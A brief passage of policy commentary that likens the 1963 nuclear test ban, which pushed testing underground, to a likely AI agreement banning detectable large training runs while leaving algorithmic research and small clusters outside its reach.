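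The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and its signatories moved their testing there. AI negotiators are most likely to face a similar compromise. Governments could agree to ban huge training runs, which they can find, and leave out algorithmic research and small clusters, which they mostly can't.
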